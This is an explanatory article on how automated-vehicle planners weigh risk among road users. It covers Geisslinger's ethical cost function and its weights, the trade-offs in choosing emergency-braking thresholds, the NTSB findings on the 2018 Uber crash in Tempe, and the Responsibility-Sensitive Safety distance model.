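The researchers fitted the constants to NHTSA crash records, with one set for people inside vehicles and another for people without that protection. The term c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. H is the probability that the crash causes an injury of grade three ("serious") or worse on a standard medical scale.

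Under this measure, two crashes that are both almost certain to injure someone seriously get nearly the same score, even if one is much more likely to kill. The researchers did not want to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, and the scale lets them avoid doing so, but in such cases it also gives little weight to whether the person would survive. They left out property damage, and also age, sex and quality of life, which ethics committees and the law in many countries bar from such calculations.

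The researchers also had to correct the crash records, which showed more harm when a car was hit on the driver's side because the driver's seat is always occupied and the passenger seat is often empty. A planner fitted to the raw data would have learned to steer toward the passenger side, so the researchers treated the two sides as equal. The planner also can't detect how many people are in another vehicle. Its formulas count a car carrying five people as one road user, the same as a cyclist.

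### A limit on risk

The planner sorts the trajectories into four levels before it compares their costs. From lowest to highest, the levels contain trajectories that the car could not physically drive, those that lead to a collision, those that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, and valid ones. The planner always picks from the highest level that contains any trajectories, so the car takes one that exceeds the risk limit only if there are no valid ones.

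The limit applies to each road user. Since the car's own occupants could be hurt in a collision with any of several others, the planner combines their risks, treating them as independent:

combined risk = 1 − (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × …

The planner combines risks of 0.02 and 0.03 into a total risk of 0.049. It doesn't combine risks this way for other people, because the car cannot detect all the dangers they face.

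Geisslinger shows the effect of a risk limit with a simulated country road, where the car is stuck behind a slow scooter and lorries are coming the other way. Without a limit, the car overtakes, because its cost function penalises it for driving below its target speed. The further below that speed it falls, the more risk it accepts to get past. With a limit of one in ten million, the overtaking trajectories are no longer valid, so the car stays behind the scooter without needing a specific rule about scooters. This works only if the planner looks far enough ahead. With a horizon of one second instead of two, the car could start to pull out before its calculations included the danger.

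People already accept such risk limits, though less explicitly. Anyone who sets an urban speed limit is deciding how much danger to allow for the sake of traffic flow. In software, the limit is a specific number that people can publish and argue about.

### Four aims in one formula

For valid trajectories, the planner adds up three costs:

J_total = J_Risk + J_Comfort + J_Mobility

If no trajectory is valid, it drops comfort and mobility and goes by J_Risk alone. That cost has four terms, which stand for different views of what makes a distribution of risk acceptable:

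J_Risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − (w_B / n) × J_R

Here n is the number of road users and each w is a weight. The version above is from Geisslinger's dissertation. The preprint repeats J_B in place of J_R, which would make the first term cancel out.

**Total risk.** J_B is the average of everyone's risk:

J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_n) / n

The B stands for Bayes, the researchers' name for this principle. A planner that used only this term would minimize overall risk, no matter who bore it.

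**Equality.** J_E is the average gap between two road users' risks:

J_E = (sum of |R_i − R_j| over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

It counts against a trajectory that keeps the total low by loading the danger onto one person.

**The worst-off.** J_M depends only on the worst harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely it is:

J_M = (largest H)^γ

This term leaves out probabilities, which are usually tiny, so unaltered it would far outweigh the others. The researchers shrink it with an exponent, γ, of at least 1. With γ at 5, a harm of 0.5 counts as 0.031 and a harm of 0.25 as only 0.001. The exponent therefore acts as another weight, making this term depend almost entirely on severe harm.

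**Responsibility.** J_R reduces the weight of people who are themselves responsible for the danger:

J_R = r₁ × R₁ + r₂ × R₂ + … + r_n × R_n

Each r runs from 0, for someone with no responsibility, to just under 1. Together, the first and last terms multiply each person's risk by (1 − r). The risk to a cyclist who ran a red light and has an r of 0.5 counts half as much as the same risk to a cyclist who stopped. Since r never reaches 1, everyone's risk keeps some weight, so the planner cannot lower the sum of these two terms by endangering a rule-breaker on purpose.

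To assign responsibility, the planner works out the area each person could reach while obeying traffic law. Anyone who collides outside that area bears responsibility for the collision. Motor vehicles always bear a little responsibility because their mass makes them dangerous. A driver who runs into the vehicle in front bears more, because that driver had more ways to avoid the collision.

Geisslinger gives three invented choices in which a planner using only one of the first three terms would do something most people would reject or at least question. In each, the term in the third column favours option A.

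| Option A | Option B | Favours A | Favour B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0, the other is safe | Both have a 50% chance of harm 0.6 | Total risk | Equality, worst-off |
| Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1, the other is safe | Equality | Total risk, worst-off |
| Both are certain to be hurt, with harms of 0.6 and 0.5 | Both have a 50% chance of harm 1.0 | Worst-off | Total risk, equality |

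The second row is the most alarming. A car that followed only the equality term would injure two people as badly as possible, because they would then be equally badly off.

Even the division by n in the total-risk term affects how the car treats people, because it changes how much each person's risk counts against lost time. A risk of 0.040 to a cyclist adds 0.013 to J_B when there are three road users nearby, but only 0.002 when there are twenty. This term therefore gives the car less reason to slow down for the same cyclist on a busy street than on a quiet one. The division doesn't affect comparisons of total risk between two trajectories, since n is the same for both. The researchers divided by n to keep the costs on the same scale in any traffic, which is a reasonable technical aim. A developer who wanted every cyclist to get the same protection would have to compensate elsewhere, for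 example with the risk limit.

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) borrows the formula's total-risk, equality and worst-off terms to train a driving network rather than to score trajectories.

### When a weight changes who bears the risk

A small example shows how much can depend on these weights. A car has to pass a cyclist while another car is coming the other way. Trajectory A stays close to the cyclist, and trajectory B moves out toward the oncoming car. The example uses invented figures, leaves out the worst-off and responsibility terms, and treats the two trajectories as equally fast and comfortable.

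| | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the car's occupants | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.040 | 0.015 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Sum of the three risks | 0.052 | 0.055 |
| Average risk, J_B | 0.0173 | 0.0183 |
| Average gap, J_E | 0.0253 | 0.0133 |

A is better on total risk by 0.001, and B is better on equality by 0.012, so the car switches from A to B once the equality weight exceeds one twelfth of the total-risk weight. The car chooses the option with the lower weighted score. With w_B at 1 and w_E at 0.05, A scores 0.0186 and B scores 0.0190, so the car passes close to the cyclist. With w_E at 0.10, A scores 0.0199 and B scores 0.0197, so it moves out. By raising one weight by 0.05 months earlier, someone has cut the cyclist's risk by more than half and tripled the passengers' risk.

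A limit on risk can rule out a trajectory whatever the weights. If no one may face a risk above 0.035, the planner rejects trajectory A, because the cyclist would face 0.040. But if the limit is 0.025, both trajectories break it, since the occupants face 0.030 on B. With no valid trajectory left, the planner goes back to comparing costs, and if the equality weight is low, it picks A. A developer who tightens the limit without checking for this could put the cyclist in more danger.

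Responsibility can also change the result. Suppose the cyclist has broken a minor rule and the planner assigns an r of 0.2. With the cyclist's share reduced, the risks now sum to 0.044 for A and 0.052 for B. The equality weight must now reach two ninths of the total-risk weight for the car to move out, nearly three times the earlier threshold.

This example simplifies the planner by giving the occupants a single risk. The real planner applies the equality term to each possible collision separately. It has information about all the dangers to the car but only some of the dangers to everyone else, so adding up the car's dangers would always make the car look worse off than it is.

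The responsibility term also raises a problem that no choice of weight would solve. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that someone who runs into the road carelessly differs from someone running for their life, and that the car can't tell them apart. Children are a more common case. The planner ignores age, for good reasons, so it can't excuse a child. If its traffic rules treated crossing between queuing cars as a violation, it would discount the risk to a nine-year-old like the girl in Santa Monica as much as the risk to a reckless adult. Until somebody solves this, a developer would do better to leave the term out, or at least to keep r at zero for pedestrians.

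### Results from 2,000 simulated scenes

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenes from CommonRoad, a public collection that covers city streets, country roads and motorways in several countries. Some scenes come from recordings of real traffic, and researchers built others to be dangerous. The team gave all the principles equal weight and compared the planner with a standard one, which took no account of risk, and a selfish one, which minimised only the risk to its own car. The team left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users follow fixed paths and never react to the car.

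For each planner, the researchers looked at the hundred highest risks in each group of road users. Both planners that took risk into account lowered these risks for every group compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner put other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at clearly lower risk than the selfish one did, while the car's own risk stayed about the same. The results from simulated crashes were less clear. Total harm to others was similar under both planners, which the researchers attributed partly to the small number of accidents.

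The dissertation repeats the comparison with survey-based weights of 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off. It also tests each principle alone. The table shows the total harm from all the simulated crashes, where 1 is the worst possible harm to one road user. Geisslinger counts vulnerable road users among third parties, so the column for others is the third-party figure minus the figure for vulnerable road users.

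| Planner | The car itself | Vulnerable road users | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ignores risk) | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Combined, survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |

With the combined planner, vulnerable road users suffered 56% less harm than with the selfish planner, and total harm fell by 2%. Harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07, about twice the 0.51 increase for the automated car. Geisslinger describes the change as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the automated car. The exchange may well be fair, since people in other vehicles are protected by a vehicle body, but it is easier to ask a developer's own passengers to accept extra risk than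 to ask strangers who never chose to ride in the car.

The combined planner caused slightly less harm to vulnerable road users than the planner that minimised only total risk, and slightly more harm overall, but there were too few crashes for either difference to mean much. Nearly all of the improvement over the selfish planner came from counting other people's risk at all. Equality, used alone, protected vulnerable road users best but caused 36% more total harm than the total-risk planner. The worst-off principle makes a car avoid the worst possible harm, however unlikely, which sometimes means steering into a more likely one. Vulnerable road users fared worse under it than under the selfish planner, although it might seem to favour them.

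Adding a risk limit to the combined planner reduced total harm further, from 15.21 to 14.13 with a limit of one in a thousand and to 12.00 with a limit of one in a hundred thousand. At one in a million, harm rose to 12.73. Geisslinger suspects that the simulation caused this rise, because its other vehicles cannot brake for a car that slows down or stops for safety, so they hit it. The problem in the cyclist example may also have contributed, since a very strict limit more often leaves the planner without a valid trajectory.

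These figures don't predict what would happen on a real road. The scenes are unusually dangerous, and real drivers would brake or swerve to avoid the car. The comparison between planners is more informative, because all of them faced the same scenes. Geisslinger found that the selfish and ethical planners were hard to tell apart in a single scene, although over 2,000 scenes the ethical one halved the harm to vulnerable road users. Riding in a car is therefore unlikely to reveal which of the two it uses, and an auditor would need the formula or a very large number of test runs to find out.

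### What other people can see

Tolksdorf and colleagues, most of them at Eindhoven University of Technology, think the Munich planner still assesses risk too much from the car's point of view. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may have precise information about where both vehicles are going, but the other driver doesn't know the car is there and may be about to change lanes. The manoeuvre can therefore be low-risk based on the car's information but high-risk based on the other driver's.

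They go too far when they write that the earlier planner ignores any such asymmetry, because its harm model assigns far more harm to a cyclist than to the car that hits the cyclist. But they are right that the planner leaves out what other people know about the car.

Their own planner estimates two risks for each other road user, the risk to the car and the risk to that person. The second depends on how well the person can predict what the car will do. The researchers then compare three costs:

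egoistic cost: J_e = average risk to the car from each other road user

altruistic cost: J_a = average risk to each other road user from the car

collective cost: J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2

They add up each cost over the planning period, discounted over time, and balance it against how closely the car keeps to its intended path and speed. The collective cost amounts to a total-risk principle with no equality term, so it would allow a high risk to one person if that lowered the total.

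The team ran 683 CommonRoad scenes: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge and 65 recorded on an American highway. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of approaching traffic, while the collective car waited for another vehicle to pass. The altruistic planner had the worst overall results. It put its own car in considerable danger without consistently protecting others much better.

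Considering others slowed the car only a little. At T-junctions, the collective car covered about 1% less distance than the egoistic one. In the merging scenes, it got slightly further when others could predict its movements well, because it could then safely take a narrow gap. Otherwise, it dropped back and merged behind the next vehicle.

These percentages measure calculated risk, so crashes would not necessarily fall by the same amount. The other road users in these scenes also cannot react to the car. More importantly, the researchers set other road users' uncertainty about the car's movements by hand, as low, moderate or high, because few good models yet exist of what a driver knows about nearby cars. On a real road, the software would have to estimate this. If it wrongly assumed that a driver had seen the car, it would move the car into the narrow gap when it should hold back. A developer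 using this method would have to choose how much awareness the software assumes in others, and the safer default is to assume that nobody has seen the car.

### Principles out of context

Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo objected to the Munich planner a few months later in the same journal, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo hold that the planner takes some of its principles out of context and that these can directly conflict in certain situations.

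The second charge is true, but it does little to undermine the planner. Its designers knew that the principles conflict, and Geisslinger's three invented choices are meant to illustrate this. The designers combined several principles because each one goes wrong alone. When the principles conflict, though, the outcome depends on the weights, and none of the principles determines what those should be. "Total risk" and "equality" therefore don't fully explain why the car passed so close to the cyclist. It did so because a person set the second weight below one twelfth of the first.

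The objection about context is more serious, particularly for the worst-off term. The researchers trace this term to the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked what basic institutions people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. Rawls argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible, partly because they could not estimate their chances of ending up there. A car's planning software does estimate the chances, several times a second, but the worst-off term ignores them. The term also did poorly in the simulation, where using the worst-off principle alone caused almost as much harm as ignoring risk entirely. A developer could reasonably drop the term and protect people from extreme risks with a limit, which takes probability into account.

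### The numbers left for society

Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights only as an example and did not recommend any particular weights. They also left open the maximum acceptable risk and how much responsibility each violation should carry. In their view, these numbers should come from a consensus among all road users, and might differ between countries, cultures or even individuals.

The survey behind the dissertation's weights was a first attempt to find such a consensus. It asked people nine questions, each a choice between two ways of dividing risk between two strangers. Geisslinger removed those who had clicked through too fast, which left 247 people, 80% of them men and most of them young and German. For 81% of them, some combination of the three principles could account for all nine answers, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. The principles seem to capture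 much of how these people think about risk. But the respondents disagreed widely about the weights, above all for the worst-off, and Geisslinger acknowledges that an average of their answers is a compromise and not a consensus.

It is also doubtful whether the answers apply to driving. The survey used large probabilities, such as an 80% chance of injury, while the average risk to the car in the simulation was about 3 in 100,000. Someone who would accept a worse total to spare one person from near-certain injury might not care about equality when everybody's risk is tiny. A better survey would use risks of the size found in driving and cover which settings people would accept as well as which they prefer.

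Both planners are research tools that their makers have tested in simulation, and no company is known to use either in cars on sale or in service. But a company whose cars choose trajectories with a cost function has to set the weights before society agrees on them, since leaving out other people's risk amounts to giving it a weight of zero.

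## Choosing when the car brakes hard and how much distance it keeps

The software has to estimate how likely it is that a cyclist is there before it can weigh the cyclist's risk against a passenger's. Sensors pick up steam, plastic bags and reflections from street lamps, and they occasionally miss a person. When developers decide how sure the software must be before the car brakes hard, they balance needless hard stops against braking too late. They can also make emergencies rarer by having the car keep more distance, though this has drawbacks too.

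### Pricing the two mistakes

Suppose the system gives a probability p that a hazard is real. If the car brakes hard for nothing, the cost is C_false, which covers the jolt to passengers and the danger from the traffic behind. If the car carries on and the hazard is real, the cost is C_miss. In the simplest version, the right decision costs nothing, so:

expected cost of braking = (1 − p) × C_false

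expected cost of carrying on = p × C_miss

Braking is the cheaper choice when the first is smaller than the second, which happens when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold for braking depends only on how much worse the developer considers a missed hazard than a needless stop. If a missed hazard is treated as 99 times as bad, the car should brake once the probability of a real hazard passes 1%. At 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10%. In cases right at the threshold, a car set to 1% makes 99 needless stops for every real hazard, and a car set to 10% makes nine. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives the same formula for deciding when to offer a donated kidney outside the usual order of patients.

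This version assumes that braking prevents all the harm, and often it only reduces it. If braking prevents a share s of the harm, the threshold becomes

C_false / (C_false + s × C_miss)

When needless hard braking counts as 1 unit of harm and a crash as 99, the car should brake hard at a 1% chance of a crash if braking would prevent all the harm. If braking would prevent only half, the threshold rises only to about 2%, so braking is still worthwhile in a crash that the car can't avoid. But if a developer counts only complete avoidance as a benefit, s, the share of harm prevented, drops to zero in such a crash. The threshold then rises to 100%, and the car never brakes hard, even when a collision is certain.

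Some false alarms are also more dangerous than others. A hard stop on an empty street does little harm, but the same stop with a lorry close behind could kill someone. How long the car brakes matters too. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores errors by the braking or steering they would require. In one recorded scene, an object that wasn't there would have required only mild braking at any moment, but it persisted for 24 frames and got the worst score of the false detections examined. A simple count of false alarms would have given it the same weight as the others.

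### Thresholds in practice

*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes an entry to a driving-simulation contest. With the team's first settings, the emergency brake triggered at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions, but it also triggered in 29 of 46 sampled runs where it should have stayed off. Parked cars at the kerb caused most of these false alarms. The detector drew a rectangle around each parked car, and when the camera saw the car at an angle, the rectangle's lower corners stuck out into the lane. False alarms mattered less in the contest than they would on a road, because a car could be hit from behind without losing its score for the scene. A team that cared only about winning would therefore have reason to make its brake too sensitive for real traffic.

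*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) makes the opposite choice. Its brake is a last resort, separate from the main driving software, and the researchers tuned it to avoid false alarms. In simulations of something crossing the car's path, it braked in 1.12% of the trials that called for no braking. It also failed to brake in 8,387 of the 34,663 collisions it could have prevented, or nearly a quarter. The researchers accept these misses because they expect the main software to handle any crossing that stays visible for several scans, and this is reasonable as long as the software does so.

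Because real hazards are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 1.12% can make most of this brake's stops needless. If one crossing in a thousand were a real hazard, the brake would stop the car needlessly about 15 times for each necessary stop.

The same setting can also produce different results after dark. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) tested a system in which a camera has to confirm what the radar reports. To avoid missing obstacles, the researchers set its threshold at 0.025, well below the 0.080 that gave the best overall balance, and it caught 99.4% of real obstacles. More than three quarters of its confirmations were correct in daytime, but only 27% were in the evening, because street lighting and reflective surfaces interfered with the camera. A developer who uses one threshold at all hours is in effect accepting a larger share of false confirmations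 at night.

The European Union has required automatic emergency braking on newly registered cars since July 2024, but engineers don't always agree on what counts as a false alarm. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) reports that test engineers often rely on their own judgement to decide whether an intervention was justified. If a pedestrian steps toward the kerb and stops, one engineer may call the braking prudent and another may call it a fault. C_false therefore depends on human opinion even before anyone assigns it a number.

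### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9:58 on a Sunday evening, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. Uber had installed its own automated driving system on the car, a Volvo XC90. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if anything went wrong, but a television show was streaming on her phone and she was looking down. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. This account follows the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

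Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. At full braking, the car could have stopped in less than a quarter of that distance. The table shows how the software classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
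| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path |

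The car slowed slightly near the end, but only because it was going to turn right at the next junction.

Herzberg walked steadily across the road, but the software never predicted that she would continue. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been and based its prediction on what objects of the new class usually do. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and ignored them unless they were directly in the way.

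This kind of fault can occur in systems other than Uber's. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated a car that briefly stopped detecting the vehicle ahead on a highway. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as newly detected. Emergency braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision.

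Uber's designers had also made no provision for jaywalkers. The software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber almost certainly knew that such crossings were common enough to matter. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators, who were trained to deal with jaywalkers, told the NTSB that they routinely met them.

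### One second of "action suppression"

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around Herzberg, and the software recognised an emergency. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. A deceleration of 7 m/s² means that the car loses 7 metres per second of speed every second. Jerk is the rate at which the deceleration changes, and at 5 m/s³ the brakes need 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s².

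In an emergency, Uber's system held back its braking for one second, which the company called "action suppression". According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber worried that its unfinished software would react to hazards that weren't there and make extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the car alerted its operator as it held back the braking, but the NTSB found that the alert came only when the second was over.

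After the one-second delay, Uber's system braked as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake as hard as it could just to make a crash less severe.

These rules worked badly together. A situation counted as an emergency only if the permitted braking was already too weak to prevent a collision. After a one-second delay in hard braking, the car would be even closer, so the permitted braking could work only if the person had moved or the software had changed its prediction. If the person stayed in the car's path, the delay guaranteed that the car would not brake hard at all. The car struck Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

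### The same second with other settings

The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22.3 metres from Herzberg at the start of that second, which is enough to estimate what other settings would have done. For constant braking, the estimates use the earlier formula for impact speed, with v at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) and no reaction time unless the table gives a lag. If the braking builds gradually at a jerk j, the car travels v × t − j × t³ / 6 in t seconds and slows by j × t² / 2. The strongest braking in the table, 0.92 g or about 9 m/s², is what Tempe police found the car could achieve on that road.

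| Setting, from 1.2 s before impact | Result |
|---|---|
| Braking held back (what happened) | Hits at 39 mph |
| Braking builds at 5 m/s³ | Hits at about 35 mph |
| Braking builds at 20 m/s³, up to 7 m/s² | Hits at about 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | Hits at about 17 mph |
| 0.92 g after a lag of 0.2 s | Hits at about 14 mph |
| 0.92 g at once | Stops about 1.6 m short |

These calculations are simplified and don't reconstruct the crash. They treat Herzberg as standing still, ignore the gentle slowing already under way, and in most rows assume the brakes respond faster than real ones do. The order of the results is more reliable than the exact speeds.

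Removing only action suppression, the most notorious part of the design, would have achieved little. The jerk limit of 5 m/s³, which sounds like a matter of passenger comfort, would still have taken away most of the benefit of braking, and the car would have hit Herzberg only about 4 mph slower. The car also needed to decelerate at 8.4 m/s² to stop in 22.3 metres. The brakes could do this, but the software did not allow it, so the collision was "unavoidable" partly because of a limit Uber had chosen.

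The NTSB reported other evidence that supports this. Volvo simulated the crash with the XC90's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 cases, varying Herzberg's speed and angle. Its system began to brake 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, which the arithmetic above leaves out. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also recreated the crash on a track with a dummy. In those tests, the factory system either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the speed of impact.

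The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator could have stopped in time by braking fully no later than about 2 seconds before impact, while the table gives 1.2 seconds as the latest time. The NTSB's figure matches the 2.1 seconds it calculated the car would need to stop. But a car braking steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered in the same time at its original speed, so it can start braking later and still avoid the collision. The NTSB's estimate is therefore cautious, which makes sense for a person who also has to move a foot to the brake.

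### Relying on a person as the backup

Uber had some reason to fear false alarms. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB didn't attribute these to needless braking, but they show that traffic behind was a real danger. The NTSB also accepted that briefly delaying a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a system expected to make mistakes. It criticised Uber for combining the delay with a design that wouldn't brake just to make a crash less severe, which removed layers of protection.

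The cost formula shows how much the design depended on the operator. If the operator fails to step in with probability q, a missed hazard causes harm only that often, and the threshold becomes

C_false / (C_false + q × C_miss)

With costs of 1 and 99 and an operator who fails one time in a hundred, the car needn't brake until the probability of a hazard reaches about 50%. But the operator in Tempe had spent 34% of the time that the car was moving looking down toward her phone. If that is a rough guide to how often she would have failed, the threshold should have been about 3%. A developer can't choose a sensible braking threshold without measuring how well its backup works. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators and rarely checked the recordings. (The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor.)

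### What Uber changed

When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had changed nearly every design choice that mattered in the Tempe crash. According to the NTSB, the software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. It no longer held back braking in an emergency, and it braked even if that would only make a crash less severe. Uber raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³ and moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. According to the NTSB's final report, the software could also now treat a pedestrian as intending to cross the road away from a crosswalk.

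Uber then ran the recorded sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. The new version classified Herzberg correctly at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact, so no emergency would have arisen. This is strong evidence that people's design choices determined the outcome, since the street, the sensor data and Herzberg's movements were the same. It is weaker evidence that the new software was safe in general, because its engineers already knew about the case.

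Uber also reported no increase in hard braking for false hazards after it dropped the delay. But by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At low speed, the car has more time to check a doubtful shape, and a needless stop does less harm. Uber had not shown that it could drop the delay at 45 mph without more false alarms. If it couldn't, keeping the cars slow until it could was better than keeping the delay.

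### Keeping a distance that makes hard braking rare

A car that leaves enough room seldom has to make a last-second decision. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for calculating how much room is enough. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology owned by Intel.

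They wanted a mathematical guarantee because they doubted that test driving could ever show a car to be safe enough. In their view, society would accept no more than one death per billion hours of driving. Showing that a car met this standard would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

They also thought it impossible to guarantee that a car would never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on every side, can't stop them all from hitting it. The only way to rule that out is to stay in the car park. They aimed instead for a car that never causes a crash, and built the model on five rules:

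- do not hit someone from behind;
- do not cut in recklessly;
- right of way is given, not taken;
- be careful where visibility is limited;
- if you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

For the first rule, they imagine the worst that could reasonably happen. The car in front brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond and might even be accelerating during that moment, and only then does it brake. The smallest safe distance is

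d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_own) − v_f² / (2 × b_front)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the most the rear car might accelerate before it responds. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b_own, and b_front is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car travels while stopping. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

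Suppose that both cars are doing 20 metres per second (45 mph) and that a is 3 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 seconds, front-car braking of 8 m/s² and own braking of 4 m/s², the four terms are 10, 0.4, 57.8 and 25 metres:

d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43 metres

| Own braking | Front car's braking | Response time | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 43 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 24 m |
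| 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 0.5 s | 29 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 1.0 s | 41 m |

When the distance falls below this figure, the situation counts as dangerous under the model, and the rear car must make a "proper response". During the response time, it may accelerate by no more than a. After that, it must brake by at least b_own until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than b_front. A similar formula sets the safe sideways distance, and a car that gets too close must stop drifting toward the other car.

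The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions starts with the rear car at a safe distance. Whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the proper response either restores a safe distance or stops the car without a collision, so the car is safe again before the next such episode. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that verifies every step of a proof, to confirm that this part of the model rules out collisions along the direction of travel.

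### What the guarantee depends on

The proof applies only if its assumptions are true, and a theorem prover can't check whether they are. The car that keeps 24 metres does so because its developer assumed braking of 6 m/s². If a wet road allows only 4 m/s², then in the worst case the formula covers, the car hits the stopped car ahead at about 28 mph. If the road is dry but the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it hits that car at about 17 mph.

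Longer distances protect against such surprises but reduce the number of cars a road can carry. With cars 5 metres long, one lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour with gaps of 43 metres and about 2,500 with gaps of 24 metres. Other drivers will also move into a 43-metre gap, which makes the distance unsafe and forces the car to fall back.

The figure a developer chooses for the car's own braking sets both the distance the car keeps and how hard it has to brake when that distance runs short. Choosing 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² shortens the gap but makes the car brake sharply more often, which is uncomfortable for its passengers and alarming for whoever is behind. The lower figure is the better choice on roads where the longer gap doesn't clog traffic.

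Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged this trade-off. If a developer assumed that the car ahead could stop instantly, the model would almost never be wrong, but traffic could not flow. They argued that regulators should set the values, because these determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about everyone else. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), the model permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, and the line between the two depends on what a particular society accepts.

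### Who chooses the numbers

IEEE, an international association of engineers, published a standard called IEEE 2846 in April 2022. It lists what a developer must assume about other road users in a set of common situations. For example, when the self-driving car is following another car, the developer must set a limit on how hard the car ahead might brake. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the limits include walking speed, how quickly the person might change direction and how long they take to respond.

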